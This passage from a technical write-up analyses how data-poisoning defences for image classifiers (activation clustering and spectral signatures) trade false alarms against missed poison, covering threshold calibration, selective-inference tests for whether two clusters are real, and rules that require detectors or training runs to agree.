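If each clean class has a 1% chance of being flagged and classes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 35% for the 43 classes of GTSRB and 87% for 200 classes. Classes in one run are probably not independent, so for ten classes the chance could be anywhere from 1%, if all the alarms occur in the same runs, to 10%, if no two ever do. Dividing the target run-level rate by the number of classes keeps false alarms within the target in every case. For ten classes and a 1% target, however, this requires a per-class rate of 0.1%, which is much harder to establish than a run-level rate of 1%.

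Calibrating the threshold on clean runs can cause a detector to miss poison. If a single class caused each of Tamang's alarms, the smallest minority share in the five clean CIFAR-10 runs was 30%. A guard set just below 30% would still give a false alarm in one new clean run in six, on average, and would miss the 5% attack. More clean runs can only lower the smallest share, so a defender who wants fewer false alarms must accept missing heavier attacks.

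### Testing whether two clusters are real

Tamang suggests replacing the guard with a calibrated statistical test. A t-test of whether the two clusters have different means fails when an algorithm has found the clusters. Suppose a class of 5,000 images forms a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and k-means splits it in the middle. The two halves have means about 1.6 apart and standard deviations of about 0.6 each. The t-statistic is about 94, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of two groups, although the class has only one.

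The t-test assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone saw the data. K-means uses the data to make the groups as different as possible, so a large difference between them is expected. Statisticians call this double dipping, because the same data are used to form the hypothesis and to test it.

Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, corrected the test for this. (This Chen is not the one who developed activation clustering.) Their p-value compares the observed difference only with datasets that k-means would have split in the same way:

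$$p = \Pr\left( \lVert \bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2 \rVert \ge \text{observed distance} \;\middle|\; \text{k-means returns these clusters} \right)$$

The p-value assumes that the true means are equal. When k-means cuts a bell curve in half, the means of the two halves are typically about 1.6 standard deviations apart, so this distance does not give a small p-value and the test raises no alarm.

The correction has a large effect. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025), which compares forecast accuracy across groups, simulated cases in which k-means had split one true group in two. Two versions of the ordinary test found a difference in 100% and 99.2% of these cases, while the corrected versions found one in 4.7% and 9.2%.

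Clustering the first half of the images and testing the second doesn't solve the problem. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that clustering the first half gives no labels for the second, and that the tester can assign those labels only by looking at the second half's data. In the bell-curve example, the tester would assign each image in the second half to the nearer centre, which would split that half down the middle too, so the t-statistic would still be about 66.

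The corrected test is also hard to apply to a network's activations, because the defender has to estimate from the same images how widely activations vary within a group. If the defender treats the whole class as one group, a real gap between two groups inflates the estimate, and the test misses poison. If the defender uses the variation within the clusters that k-means found, the estimate is too small, and false alarms return. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) examines this trade-off between false alarms and missed differences.

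*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) comes closest to activation clustering. It extends the correction to k-means on a neural network's features, provided that the network is piecewise affine, meaning that it behaves like a linear function within each region of its input space. Networks built from convolutions and ReLU activations have this property. In a poisoning defence, however, the network has also trained on the images that the defence clusters, so the data influence the activations as well as the split.

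The most serious limitation is that many clean classes contain two groups, so even a test that detects groups perfectly would flag them. If sedans and SUVs in the same class have different mean activations, a valid test should report a difference, and with 5,000 images it can detect a small one. The simulations of forecasts showed the same effect. When true groups varied internally, the corrected tests rejected equality because the clusters differed.

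The test is therefore most useful as an addition to the guard. A detector could flag a cluster only if it is small enough and the test finds two groups. This would remove false alarms that occur when k-means splits a single population unevenly, but not those caused by natural subgroups. It would rarely reduce detection much when the poisoned images are far from the clean images, though the detector might miss a subtle attack whose poisoned images lie among the clean ones.

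The tester can also compare the real class with artificial ones, an approach that *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), another review, calls synthetic-null calibration. A simple version generates artificial activations for a class with one group, runs the detector on them many times, and counts how often the minority share is as small as the real one. This requires no training, but the result depends heavily on the shape of the artificial data. Activations drawn from a bell curve nearly always split close to 50/50, so any clean class with a long tail would look suspicious by comparison.

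### Requiring agreement

Another way to reduce false positives is to remove an image only if two detectors flag it. Tamang's stricter rule requires an image to be flagged by both clustering and the 10% cutoff on spectral scores. In the one run where the study compares the two rules in detail, on chest X-rays with 5% poisoning, clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned images and flagged no clean ones. Requiring agreement therefore could not reduce false positives, and it cut the number caught to 145 (61.7%).

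The 10% cutoff accounts for all the missed poison. The normal class had 1,449 images after the attack, so the rule could flag only about 145, and all 145 it flagged were poisoned. If poison makes up a share $s$ of the class, the rule can catch at most $0.1/s$ of it, so it misses a larger share when the attack is heavier. The limit is 62% in this run and would be 30% for the 5% attack on CIFAR-10. A cutoff that matched the amount of poison would avoid these misses, but the defender doesn't know that amount.

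Requiring these two detectors to agree also removes fewer false positives than it would if their errors were independent. In that case, a clustering detector that flagged 3% of clean images and a spectral cutoff at 10% would agree on only 0.3%. But both detectors use the same activations, so their errors overlap. When k-means splits off 30% of a clean class, the centre of that cluster is 2.3 times as far from the class mean as the centre of the larger one, so its images tend to have high spectral scores as well. This may be why the stricter rule removed neither of Tamang's false alarms on clean data.

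The defender can instead require agreement across seeds, by training several networks and removing only the images that the detector flags every time. Suppose a share $c$ of clean images is unusual enough for the detector to flag them in every run, and it flags each of the others with probability $r$, independently in each run. After $m$ runs, the false-positive rate is

$$c + (1 - c)\,r^m$$

If $c$ is 1% and $r$ is 2%, the rate is 2.98% with one run, 1.04% with two and almost exactly 1% with three. Further runs cannot reduce it below 1%. Requiring the runs to agree removes flags that depend on one particular network, but images that show rare kinds of object, have wrong labels or are repeated can look unusual to every network. Poisoned images also look unusual to every network, so they stay flagged.

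The same reasoning applies to whole classes. If clean runs raise an alarm 40% of the time, as in Tamang's five runs, requiring an alarm in all of three runs lowers the rate to at most 6.4%, and less if the alarms fall in different classes. Requiring an alarm in only two of the three could leave the rate as high as 35%. A class with a natural subgroup that falls under the guard in 95% of runs would still be flagged 86% of the time under the three-run rule.

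Requiring runs to agree on the flagged class would not have reduced detection in Tamang's lighter CIFAR-10 attacks. At 1% and 5% poisoning, the detector caught 92% and 96% of the poison on average, with so little variation that it must have flagged the airplane class with every seed. Requiring agreement on individual images would reduce detection. If each of three runs missed a different 4% of the poison, requiring all three to flag an image would reduce the share caught from 96% to 88%. Agreement also can't make up for a badly chosen guard. At 10% poisoning, the detector flagged nothing with any of the five networks.
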